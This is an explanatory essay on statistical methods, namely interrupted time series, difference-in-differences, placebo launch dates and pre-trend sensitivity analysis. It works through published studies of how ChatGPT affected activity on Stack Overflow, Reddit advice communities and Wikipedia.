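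The word "delve" followed a different pattern, rising from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then falling to 0.06 in 2026. Chatbots seem to have caused the sudden rise, as in the medical abstracts. Kosch and colleagues think the word faded because newer models stopped overusing it, not because authors stopped using AI. If so, a researcher who kept counting the marker words of 2024 would conclude that AI use had fallen when it may have grown.

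Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, found another change that predates chatbots. They trained language models to guess an author's native language from an academic abstract written in English. Their better model was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% of the time for those from 2023 to 2025, which might mean that authors' English has become more alike. Most of that drop had already happened by 2016–2022, and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Utami and Sasano link the earlier drop to the better machine translation that arrived around 2016. Since machine translation is also a form of AI, their result counts against the claim that ChatGPT made everyone's English alike, but not necessarily against the same claim about AI in general.

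### A comparison with a randomised experiment

The most direct way to test the method is to use it where the effect is already known from an experiment. In 2019 Katherine Baicker and Theodore Svoronos did this in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, using data from Oregon. In 2008 the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Comparing people who won the lottery with people who lost gives a reliable estimate of the insurance's effects. When Baicker and Svoronos used a single interrupted time series instead, their estimates were large, statistically significant and in the wrong direction.

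Such a result can arise when a study follows people who joined at an unusual moment in their lives. Suppose people apply for insurance when they are ill, so their monthly hospital visits climb from 10 to 14 per 100 people in the six months before they apply. Without insurance, visits would return to 10 as people recovered. With insurance, they settle at 11 because care is cheaper, so the true effect is a 10% increase. But a straight line through the earlier months predicts 18 visits after another six months, which makes insurance seem to have cut visits by 39%. A comparison with people who lost the lottery would have revealed the mistake, because their visits would have fallen too.

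This was one experiment, so it doesn't show that the method usually gets the direction wrong. A health programme that people apply for also differs from a chatbot released to everyone. But studies of online behaviour can have a similar problem if they select people by what they did just before the launch.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. They called people "consumers" if at least 80% of their posts were questions, and "producers" if at least 80% were answers. After ChatGPT came out, consumers asked fewer questions and posted more answers on average, while producers posted fewer answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped consumers write answers.

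However, some of this would probably have happened anyway. Someone who posted almost nothing but questions for a year, perhaps while learning a new language, is likely to have a more balanced year next, and so is someone who mostly answered. Because the year used to sort users ended on the day ChatGPT launched, this return to normal would begin on the same date as any effect of ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues' follow-up shows that the consumers who answered both before and after the launch posted no more answers after it (2.75 each) than before (2.77). The average rose partly because many people who had answered only occasionally stopped answering altogether. Sorting users by what they did in 2020 and starting the series in 2021 would move most of the return to normal away from the launch date.

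## Adding a comparison group: difference-in-differences

In Oregon, the people who lost the lottery showed how hospital visits would have changed without insurance. Access to ChatGPT wasn't decided by lottery, but ChatGPT was likely to harm some websites, forums and articles much less than others. Difference-in-differences uses these as the comparison group.

### From a two-by-two table to a regression

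The table shows monthly posts for the repair and gardening forums from the first section, with natural logarithms in brackets.

| | November 2022 | November 2023 | Change in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair forum | 10,000 (9.210) | 8,000 (8.987) | −0.223 |
| Gardening forum | 5,000 (8.517) | 4,500 (8.412) | −0.105 |
| Repair minus gardening | 0.693 | 0.575 | −0.118 |

The bottom right cell is the estimate, a fall of 11.1%. To see when it equals ChatGPT's effect, suppose that without ChatGPT the logarithm of a forum's posts would be a + m, where a depends only on the forum and m only on the month. After the launch, ChatGPT adds an effect β to this sum for the repair forum only.

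repair forum's change = (a_R + m_1 + β) − (a_R + m_0) = m_1 − m_0 + β

gardening forum's change = (a_G + m_1) − (a_G + m_0) = m_1 − m_0

The forum numbers cancel within each line, so it doesn't matter that the repair forum is twice as big. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the change over time that both forums share and leaves β.

With more forums and months, researchers get the same quantity from a regression:

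log(Y_pt) = α_p + λ_t + β·D_pt + e_pt

Y_pt is the number of posts on platform p in week t. The unit fixed effects, α_p, give each platform its own level, and the time fixed effects, λ_t, give each week its own shift common to all platforms. D_pt is 1 for the exposed platform after the launch and 0 otherwise, and e_pt is the variation the model doesn't explain. For the two forums and two months in the table, the regression returns exactly −0.118.

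### Parallel trends and no interference

The derivation used the same month numbers for both forums, which is the parallel trends assumption. The forums can differ in size, but the gap between them must have stayed at 0.693 without ChatGPT. If the repair forum had already been losing 5% a year relative to the gardening forum, the gap would have narrowed anyway, and ChatGPT would have caused a fall of 6.4% rather than 11.1%.

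The derivation also assumed no interference, because it gave the gardening forum no β. Suppose ChatGPT did affect gardeners, and their forum would otherwise have had 4,750 posts instead of 4,500. Without ChatGPT it would have kept 95% of its posts, so the counterfactual for the repair forum would be 9,500 posts, and ChatGPT's true effect there would be a fall of 15.8%. Suppose instead that 250 of the 4,500 gardening posts came from people who had left the repair forum. Without those posts, the gardening forum would have kept 85%, and the true effect on the repair forum would be a fall of 5.9%.

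Nobody can observe how the gap would have changed without the launch, but researchers can check whether it was stable beforehand. An event-study plot does this by replacing the single β with a separate coefficient for each week. The coefficient for one week, usually the last before the launch, is set to zero, and the others are measured against it. If the trends were parallel before the launch, the points for those weeks should scatter around zero. The points after the launch show how quickly the effect grew.

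*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) includes an event-study plot that gives reason to doubt an apparent effect of AI. On Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, headers became more common on sites with a lot of code than on other sites after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT often puts headers in its answers, so the gap could be a trace of AI, but the plot shows that it had started to open before the release.

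A plot with no visible drift can still hide one large enough to affect the estimate. A relative decline of 5% a year is about 0.1% a week, which would be invisible if each weekly estimate had a margin of error of 10%. It would still add about 2.5% to an estimate six months after the launch.

### Stack Overflow against four other sites

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues needed sites that resembled Stack Overflow but whose users were less likely to turn to ChatGPT. They chose two Stack Exchange math sites, one at university level and one for researchers (MathOverflow), because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. It scored no better than the bottom fifth of candidates on advanced high school mathematics exams. They also chose the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

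The main regression covers January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before the launch and about six months after. The coefficient is −0.163, which means that posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites. The standard error of 0.058 gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 24% for this fall. Questions alone fell by 10%, with an interval that just includes zero.

The event-study plot shows a steady decline that starts about eight weeks after the launch and levels off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Gradual adoption of ChatGPT would produce this pattern. The plot's zero point is the week before the launch, which contained Thanksgiving. If the holiday reduced posting on Stack Overflow more than on the other sites, every other point is a little too high, and the fall was larger than 25%. The 15% average doesn't have this problem, since it uses all 48 earlier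 weeks.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because of interference, and some people in Russia and China did reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The total decline puts a rough ceiling on this problem. Stack Overflow's posts fell by about a third overall and by 25% relative to the comparison sites, so posts on those sites fell by about 11%. If ChatGPT caused that entire loss, it reduced Stack Overflow's posts by the full third.

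The 25% estimate is a lower bound only with respect to this kind of error. The true effect could still be below 25% if chance, or something else that happened to Stack Overflow that winter, inflated the estimate.

The other checks vary in strength. The result held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each site its own trend and when they started the data in 2019. The falls were larger for widely used programming languages, which is also consistent with an effect of AI, and there was no similar pattern for languages with better-paid programmers.

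A breakdown by experience is harder to interpret. Relative to the comparison sites, first-time posters wrote 8% fewer posts, people with 1 to 100 earlier posts wrote 22% fewer, and those with more than 100 wrote 15% fewer. Beginners may still have been the first to leave. Newcomers to a mathematics comparison site are often students with homework, who may also have tried ChatGPT even though it was bad at algebra. If so, the comparison would understate the drop among beginners.

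The weakest check uses a survey of 89,184 developers from May 2023. Those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to post on Stack Overflow every week than similar developers who didn't, a relative difference of 2.7%. The difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than the 25% estimate. Stack Overflow recruited most respondents through its own channels, so people who had left the site were unlikely to answer. Developers also chose whether to use ChatGPT, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues don't treat this result as causal.

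### Events that affected only one site

The time fixed effects remove anything that affected all five sites equally. But Stack Overflow is the only treated site, so the estimate also includes the effect of any event specific to that site. One such event was its ban on AI-written posts, which came within a week of ChatGPT's launch.

The comparison sites rule out many alternative explanations. The mathematics sites share Stack Overflow's owner and software, so a change to the whole network would have affected them too. The Russian and Chinese sites are also about programming, so a worldwide slump in programming would have affected them. But none of the four is an English-language site about programming, so layoffs at American technology companies that winter could have reduced posting on Stack Overflow without affecting the others.

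The Russian and Chinese sites also had their own shocks. The start of the invasion of Ukraine is visible in the data from before ChatGPT's release. If it temporarily reduced posting on the Russian site, the later recovery would make Stack Overflow's relative fall look too large. The bias is probably small. The regression gives each comparison site equal weight, so even a 20% drop in Russian posting for three months would exaggerate the fall by only about 1.5 percentage points.

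The timing was worse in China, where the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions a week after ChatGPT came out and a huge wave of infections followed. If sick programmers posted less on Segmentfault, Stack Overflow's relative fall would look too small. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that their results hold without the Russian and Chinese sites, which is reassuring about both shocks. But dropping those sites leaves mathematics as the only comparison, which brings back the worry about layoffs.

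### Other ways to compare

Later studies used different comparison groups, which is useful because each has different weaknesses. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with those from the same months a year earlier. It subtracted the autumn-to-winter change in the earlier year from the same change in the later year. Questions fell markedly after ChatGPT's launch, with the largest drops in self-contained coding topics such as Python and smaller drops for tools such as Docker, where questions often depend on a company's own systems.

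Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing a community with itself a year earlier leaves any long-running trend in the estimate. This is true of a simple comparison between two winters, but Burtch and colleagues compare the change from autumn to winter in both years. A steady decline of 8% a year would lower the winter figure relative to the autumn figure by the same proportion each time, so it would cancel out. An accelerating decline would remain in the estimate, as would the effect of layoffs in the second winter.

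*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue et al., 2026) makes its comparison within Stack Overflow and estimates that questions fell by 14.09% on average and by 27.88% by May 2023. Del Rio-Chanona's similar figures of 15% and 25% also count answers, and the average for questions alone is 10%. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, an earlier conference version of Xue's study put the fall at only 2.6%, so the estimate depends on how one builds the comparison.

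The studies also disagree about who left. Xue and colleagues find larger effects among inexperienced users, and Burtch and colleagues find that the average age of accounts asking questions rose soon after the launch. Both results conflict with the small fall among first-time posters, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

In *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, Shan and Qiu (2025) studied people who used ChatGPT to write answers. These users posted more answers, which were shorter and easier to read, although very heavy use of AI weakened the gain. This is consistent with the overall fall in posts, because a site can lose a quarter of its posts while some of the people who stay post more.

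### Harder questions, and far fewer of them

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) studied the questions people still asked by comparing the year around ChatGPT's launch with the year before. It found that six months after the launch, questions were longer by 6% of a standard deviation, and code examples in Python questions were longer by 21% of a standard deviation. Questions also became more difficult, as judged by a model the researchers had trained on questions of known difficulty.

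This could mean that ChatGPT leads people to ask better questions, or only that people took the easy ones to ChatGPT. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* examined a similar question about the wording of answers by tracking 9,573 regular authors. Their use of words typical of chatbots rose about 60% as much as it did on the sites as a whole. Part of the change therefore came from people who had been posting all along, though only one of the measures gave a statistically significant result.

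Averages and shares also hide how much a site has shrunk. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that advanced questions rose from 15% of the total to 53.8% within three years of the launch, and concluded that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. But the monthly total fell from 109,120 questions in November 2022 to 4,166 in December 2025, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). If Han's shares apply to all questions, the number of advanced ones fell 86%, from about 16,400 a month to about 2,200, and the number of simple ones fell even more.

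By September 2026 the monthly total had fallen to 969. A month's count can drop later because moderators and users keep deleting questions. For July 2026, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gave 1,304 in mid-August, and KIberblick found 1,175 in late October. Because of these deletions, the true decline is probably steeper than the figures suggest.

Huxiu blames both AI and the site's strict moderation, which turned many newcomers away. Moderation may well explain the slow decline before ChatGPT. Questions fell by about 7% a year between their peak in March 2014 and November 2022, and at that rate there would have been about 82,000 in September 2026. Something new must account for most of the gap between that figure and the actual 969, and chatbots and AI coding assistants are by far the most plausible cause. Some of their effect was probably indirect, since people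 have little reason to ask questions on a site where few are left to answer.

Difference-in-differences can't measure that larger effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped at May 2023 because capable models then became available in Russia and China and AI was getting better at mathematics, which exposed the comparison sites to AI too. Stack Overflow disputes that the missing questions mean it is dying. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), one of its executives argued that people now reach the site's knowledge in other ways.

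### Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT could imitate

A researcher can also compare parts of the same website. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, using popular Wikipedia articles created since January 2020. They gave each article's title to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, asked it to write an encyclopedia entry, and measured how close its text was in meaning to the real article. They labelled articles with above-median similarity scores as similar and the rest as dissimilar, on the theory that readers have less need of an article that ChatGPT can reproduce.

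Among articles up to six months old, similar articles lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to dissimilar ones after the launch. They also lost about seven monthly edits, though that estimate was not significant at the 5% level. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a greater decline for similar articles.

However, the paper's own plot, which adjusts for article length, creation date and a common time trend, suggests that the gap opened largely because the dissimilar articles rose, while the similar articles hardly changed.

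A relative fall of 29,000 views can arise in two ways. Similar articles might drop from 100,000 views to 71,000 while dissimilar ones stay at 100,000, or similar ones might stay at 100,000 while dissimilar ones rise to 129,000. The formula gives the same answer for both. In the second case, ChatGPT may still have reduced views of the similar articles by 29,000, but only if those views would otherwise have risen by the same amount, so the claim depends on why the dissimilar articles gained views.

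There are good reasons to doubt that similar articles would have shared in the rise in readership. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could write little about later events. Dissimilar articles are therefore likely to include many about surprising events, while similar ones may cover subjects that were already familiar when the articles were created. The study also compares different articles before and after ChatGPT's launch, because an article from early 2022 was no longer new in 2023. If 2023 had bigger surprises, dissimilar articles would have gained readers even without AI. The article about ChatGPT, for example, was new, extremely popular and beyond GPT-3.5's knowledge, although Lyu and colleagues limited the influence of such extreme cases.

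Sample selection is another problem. Articles entered the sample if they were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month up to November 2023. For some articles that month came after the launch, so their inclusion depended partly on the outcome.

ChatGPT may still have taken readers from Wikipedia, but the estimate is much weaker evidence than the one for Stack Overflow, where activity on the exposed site itself clearly fell. People often leave out the comparison when they repeat the Stack Overflow result. The headline of INET Oxford's press release, *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow*, presents the relative fall as an absolute one, although the first paragraph mentions the comparison.

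### Logs or levels

Lyu and colleagues measured views in levels (plain numbers), while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used logs. This choice can change the answer considerably. In the first table, the repair forum lost 2,000 posts and the gardening forum lost 500, so a regression in levels gives an effect of −1,500 posts. The log estimate of −11.1% corresponds to −1,000 posts.

The levels version assumes that, without ChatGPT, the repair forum would have lost 500 posts, as the smaller gardening forum did, while the log version assumes it would have lost 10% of its posts. When two groups differ in size and background activity is changing, their trends can't be parallel on both scales. Logs are usually the better choice for online activity, because a holiday or a change to a search engine tends to affect large and small forums by a similar percentage.

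Measuring Wikipedia views in levels could show an effect where none exists. If similar articles had more views to begin with, a general 20% decline in readership would lower their views by a larger number than those of dissimilar articles. To explain the entire estimate, similar articles would have needed to start with about 145,000 more monthly views than dissimilar ones. That gap is large, so the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the whole result, but repeating the analysis in logs would be an easy check.

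### Counting independent observations

Del Rio-Chanona's regression has 370 observations, one for each site and week. Because of autocorrelation, they contain much less information than 370 independent observations. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that ignoring autocorrelation leads difference-in-differences studies to find effects of events that never happened.

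The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which allows errors to be correlated within a chosen group of observations. Ibrahim and Zaki cluster by community, so each Reddit forum counts as one unit no matter how many months of data it has.

Lyu and colleagues don't cluster their standard errors by article, even though the same article appears in the data for several months. If each article had four observations with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the true standard errors would be about 1.6 times the published ones. The estimate for views would still be 2.7 standard errors from zero, but the estimate for edits, which was already doubtful, would be barely more than one.

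Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cluster standard errors by month. This allows for events that affect several sites in the same month, but it treats Stack Overflow's errors in December as unrelated to its errors in January. A problem on the site that lasted all winter would break that assumption and make the interval too narrow. Clustering by site wouldn't solve this, because the usual formulas need many clusters and there are only five sites, one of them exposed.

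A simple alternative is to treat each comparison site in turn as the exposed one and count how many show an estimated change as large as Stack Overflow's. With five sites in total, Stack Overflow has a one in five chance of ranking first by luck, so the test cannot produce a p-value below 20%. Reaching the usual 5% threshold would require at least 19 comparison sites.

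## Testing the design on dates when nothing happened

Five websites are too few to show how often a gap as large as Stack Overflow's appears by chance. But many online communities have years of records from before ChatGPT, which researchers can use to test a method. They pick a *placebo date* in those years and run the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out then. The true effect is zero, so anything the analysis finds is error, and the estimate for the real launch may contain the same error.

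### Sixty-six pretend launches

Ibrahim and Zaki made this test central to their Reddit study. For the real launch, they compared 26 informational communities (the advice forums discussed in earlier sections, such as r/legaladvice) with 90 hobby communities with a similar range of sizes. The before period ran from December 2021 to May 2022, and the after period ran from December 2022 to May 2023.

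They then moved the whole comparison back in time:

1. Choose an earlier month, such as December 2018, and pretend that ChatGPT came out at the start of it.
2. Compare the next six months with the same six months a year earlier.
3. Subtract the hobby communities' change from the informational communities' change.
4. Move the pretend launch by a month and repeat.

Doing this for every month from January 2017 to June 2022 gives 66 pretend launches. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same analysis on 29 support communities and six curiosity communities. The table shows each group's change relative to the hobby communities, in log points.

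| Communities | Real launch | Average of 66 pretend launches | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 | 0.062 |
| Support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 | 0.122 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 | 0.045 |

For informational communities, the average change across pretend launches was almost zero, so the hobby communities were a fair comparison in a typical year. But many pretend launches showed changes of 5% or more, so the 5.1% rise at the real launch is no evidence that ChatGPT attracted people to these forums.

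The curiosity communities' 18.3% fall has a p-value of 0.002, so a fall this large would be very unlikely if curiosity and hobby communities had otherwise been changing at the same rate. But all 66 pretend launches also show a fall, and the fall for the real launch differs from their average by less than 1%. ChatGPT could still have had a modest effect, because a study of only six communities could not reliably detect an extra drop smaller than nearly 9%.

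The support communities show why subtracting the old trend isn't always a good solution. They had been gaining 0.104 log points a year on the hobby communities, then slipped by 0.018 at the launch. Subtracting the old average gives −0.122, which would suggest that ChatGPT cut posts by 11.5%. But the pretend launches also have a standard deviation of 0.122, so an ordinary year could easily differ from the average by that much.

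Ibrahim and Zaki also hoped to compare informational communities directly with support communities. At the pretend launch of December 2021, a year before anyone could use ChatGPT, that comparison shows a 13% fall in informational posts. They therefore report the comparison for the real launch but draw no conclusion from it.

### Why the published estimates conflict

Ibrahim and Zaki think this kind of drift helps explain why researchers disagree about whether ChatGPT reduced the number of questions people ask each other.

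*The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities* (Gao and Hahn, 2025) has the estimate closest to Ibrahim and Zaki's topic, a fall of 0.227 posts a day per 10,000 members. Ibrahim and Zaki convert this to 8.3% by dividing by the average of 2.742. A rate per member can fall even if people post as much as ever, because forums gain members and few people leave. If membership had grown by 9% while the number of posts stayed the same, the rate would have dropped by 8.3%. Comparing the forums with themselves a year earlier removes this problem only if membership was growing just as fast then.

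An earlier National University of Singapore description of what appears to be the same project covered 20 communities. Posting fell less in the health communities than in the others, but commenting fell more. The result for posts is hard to reconcile with the theory that people take their most personal questions to a chatbot first.

*Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) studies r/Sat, a forum for students preparing for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Requests to explain particular exam questions had been falling by 1.7% a month before the launch and showed no clear break afterwards. Requests for advice on how to prepare began to grow, and by July 2024 the model's estimate was more than double what the old trend predicted.

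Koonchanok suggests that ChatGPT may have moved students towards questions about strategy. But the study has no comparison group and only 16 months of data from before the launch. The SAT also changed from a paper exam to a shorter digital one, in spring 2023 abroad and spring 2024 in the United States, and the new format could have changed what students asked about.

| Study | Where | Compared with | Change in posts |
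|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Four other question-and-answer sites | −25% |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Stack Overflow | Other activity on Stack Overflow | −14% |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
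| Koonchanok | r/Sat | Its own earlier trend | No clear fall in requests for explanations, rise in requests for strategy |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit informational communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

On Reddit, support and curiosity communities moved apart by about 0.30 log points in an average year without ChatGPT, which is more than any estimate in the table. A researcher who compared the wrong communities could have found any of these results from this drift alone. This doesn't show that the other researchers did so, because Ibrahim and Zaki didn't rerun their analyses at earlier dates. Drift between Reddit communities is also weak evidence about Stack Overflow, where the fall was sudden and has since become nearly total.

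Ibrahim and Zaki accept that the two sites may differ. Stack Overflow has stricter rules on what people may ask, so someone with a borderline question has more reason to try a chatbot. Their results are harder to reconcile with those of Gao and Hahn, who also studied advice on Reddit. Gao and Hahn's topics include relationships, which Ibrahim and Zaki treat as support, so the two samples may differ. Running Gao and Hahn's analysis at a few dozen pretend launch dates would show whether it also produces an 8% fall in ordinary years.

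### How firm is the Reddit result?

The 95% interval for informational communities extends down to a fall of 3.4%, so it excludes every fall in the table. It also excludes the 18.2% drop in questions from casual Stack Exchange users that Quinn and Gutt estimated in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence on Knowledge Seeking in Online Communities*. The only published fall it does not exclude is the 2.6% that Ibrahim and Zaki attribute to Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*.

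Before computing the result, however, Ibrahim and Zaki had calculated that they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall only if it was about 14% or more. They could later rule out falls larger than 3.4% largely because their estimate happened to be a rise. If the estimate had been zero, with the same standard error, the interval would have extended to a fall of 8.1%. The 3.4% limit is valid, but a repeat of the study could easily produce a looser one.

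The pretend launches are also a reason for some caution, because their standard deviation is 0.062, larger than the usual standard error of 0.043. Using the larger figure would move the limit from 3.4% to 6.9%. Ibrahim and Zaki warn against treating the 66 results as independent, since neighbouring ones share ten of their twelve months. The five December launches overlap much less and have a standard deviation of 0.052. Five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the appropriate multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the limit becomes about 9%.

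The study is therefore strong evidence against an early fall of 14% or 25% in these communities, and reasonably good evidence against a fall of 8%. It can't show whether there was a fall of 2% or 3%.

Tests on pretend launch dates can't detect a problem that began with the real launch. People on r/houseplants, for example, sometimes ask why a leaf is turning yellow, and ChatGPT can answer that. If ChatGPT cut posts in the hobby communities by 5%, the true change in informational communities would be close to zero instead of a 5.1% rise, and the limit would move from 3.4% to 8.2%. A loss that large in the first six months seems unlikely, because Ibrahim and Zaki chose communities where people mostly share projects and photographs.

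The main comparison also ends in May 2023, so it would miss a slower effect. The 24% rise that Ibrahim and Zaki found for 2024–25 has several possible causes, including Google's deal with Reddit and machine-written posts, but it makes a large hidden fall in human posting less likely. Those causes would have had to raise posts by about a third to hide an 8.3% fall, and by about two-thirds to hide a 25% fall. Both figures assume that hobby communities are still a good comparison several years later, and there was enough earlier data for only one pretend launch of this length. In that test, posts rose by 0.092 log points in informational communities and fell by 0.561 in curiosity communities. The curiosity communities' actual fall by 2024–25 was 0.251, so subtracting the old trend would imply that AI had increased their posts by 36%, but it is more plausible that the old decline had slowed.

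### Could machine-written posts hide a fall?

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated how many machine-written posts it would take to undermine their result. The lower end of their interval is −0.034 log points, and the fall Gao and Hahn reported is −0.086. The difference of 0.052 gives Ibrahim and Zaki's threshold of 5.1 percentage points.

Their estimate that the actual difference is 2 to 3 points comes from the average score of an AI-text detector. The score rose by 0.053 in informational communities relative to hobby communities. Posts written by GPT-4o score 2.48 higher than human ones on average, so the extra machine-written share is 0.053 ÷ 2.48, or 2.1%. Posts by the newer GLM-5.2 are harder to detect and score only 1.56 higher, which gives 3.4%.

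All of these estimates are below 5.1%, but their intervals are wide. If the machine-written posts resembled GPT-4o's, the share could be as high as 4.1%. With the other three models tested, the upper limit is between 5.4% and 6.5%, so the test can't exclude a hidden fall of 8.3%. For posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates themselves ranged from 3.5% to 5.6%. The test is harder than the main result needs, though, because it uses data from 2024–25, when machine-written text was presumably far more common than in early 2023.

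Ibrahim and Zaki also checked the replies and found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in informational communities. But neither of their detectors can reliably recognise comments by GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3, so people could have posted many answers from those models without affecting the result.

### Why passing a pre-trend test is weak evidence

A more common check is the event-study plot. If no earlier week or month differs significantly from the reference period, researchers usually treat the trends as parallel. Burtch and colleagues support their Stack Overflow estimate this way, using only about nine weeks of data before the launch date in each year. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* (2022) explains why such a test can easily miss a trend large enough to produce a false effect.

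Suppose a study has one estimate for the period before ChatGPT's launch and one for the period after, each with a standard error of 0.04 log points. ChatGPT has no effect, but the exposed forum is losing 0.078 log points per period relative to the comparison forum. That drift is 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, so the test on the earlier period fails to detect it half the time. The estimate for the later period contains the same drift, so half the time the study will report a significant fall that ChatGPT did not cause. This is ten times the 5% error rate expected with a 95% interval.

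Studies that pass the test can have even larger errors on average. If the forum is shrinking, earlier periods should look busier than the reference period. If the reference period was unusually busy by chance, earlier periods are more likely to look level with it, so the study is more likely to pass. The periods after the launch then also look quieter by comparison, which exaggerates the fall. In the example, if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the average false fall grows from 0.078 to 0.094 among the studies that pass.

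Roth examined how much this matters in 12 papers from leading economics journals. For each, Roth calculated how steep a straight-line drift would have to be for the test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a drift of that size would bias the estimate by more than the effect the paper reported, and the 95% interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

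The 12 papers may still be right, since nobody knows whether their groups were drifting, and these calculations aren't a reason to stop looking at earlier trends. *In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) proposes a different test. The researcher decides in advance how much drift would be acceptable, then reports an estimate only if the earlier drift was smaller than that. The researcher also assumes that later drift was no worse and widens the interval to allow for it.

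They tried this on a pilot scheme in Vietnam that abolished district councils. For two outcomes, educational programmes and tap water, the earlier trends were close enough for them to continue, and the wider intervals included zero. For the third, agricultural centres, the earlier trends had diverged so much that the researchers gave no estimate. Under this rule, a study of Reddit's curiosity communities would probably also have given no estimate.

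### How much drift would overturn the result?

Instead of deciding whether the trends were parallel, a researcher can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do this by comparing possible drift after the launch with the worst drift before it:

largest later drift per period ≤ M × largest earlier drift per period

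The researcher chooses M. Setting it to 0 assumes exactly parallel trends, and setting it to 1 allows the groups to drift apart as quickly as they ever did before the launch. The researcher raises M until the interval includes zero, and reports the largest value at which it did not. Rambachan and Roth provide free software for this, called HonestDiD.

Suppose the gap between two forums never changed by more than 0.02 log points a month before ChatGPT, and the estimated effect six months after the launch is −0.15. If M is 1, drift could account for up to 0.02 in the first month and 0.12 by the sixth. Ignoring chance, the true effect is then between −0.27 and −0.03, so there was a fall. That conclusion fails once M reaches 1.25, because drift alone could then produce the whole −0.15.

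The Reddit study allows a rough version of this calculation. The largest change at any pretend launch was 0.133 log points, in either direction. The table shows how much upward drift would make a real fall look like the 5.1% rise that Ibrahim and Zaki found.

| True fall in informational posts | Upward drift needed | Multiple of the worst earlier change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 0.085 | 0.6 |
| 8.3% | 0.137 | 1.0 |
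| 14% | 0.201 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.338 | 2.5 |

Drift in the communities would have hidden a 25% fall only if it had been two and a half times as large as the change in their worst earlier year. Drift the same size as that change would have hidden an 8.3% fall, but it would have had to be a rise. The worst earlier change was a fall, and the largest earlier rise was 0.093.

The study of AI Overviews by Zhang and colleagues does less well on this test. Its 12% rise in Reddit comments remains significant only up to an M of 0.30, and its result for the number of people commenting only up to 0.50. The finding on comments therefore depends on the two groups of communities drifting apart less than a third as fast after the summaries arrived as they did in their worst period before. That could well be true if the worst period was a brief disturbance, and the method is strict with long studies because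 the permitted drift accumulates. Still, the 12% is much less certain than a sample of 60 million observations might suggest.

With Rambachan and Roth's method, more uncertainty about the earlier trends tends to widen the interval, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out. This is an advantage over the usual test, which is easier to pass when the estimates are noisy because few of them will differ significantly from zero.

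Researchers still have to use judgement when choosing the comparison period. A single strange month, such as the start of a pandemic, can set the limit for the whole analysis. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method by letting researchers give some earlier periods more weight than others. They should choose the weights before seeing the result, since giving an inconvenient month less weight would make almost any finding look more robust.

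Limiting the size of the drift also works poorly for a steady decline like that of the curiosity communities. For such cases, Rambachan and Roth offer another version that assumes the old trend continued but allows its slope to change by a limited amount each period. If no change is allowed, the result is a straight-line projection.

### Outcomes and groups that AI could not affect

Testing placebo dates is a good way to find trends that began before the launch, but it can't detect another event that coincided with the launch. For that, researchers need a *placebo outcome*, which the suspected confounder could have changed but the AI system couldn't. The pencils in the German wage surveys served a similar purpose.

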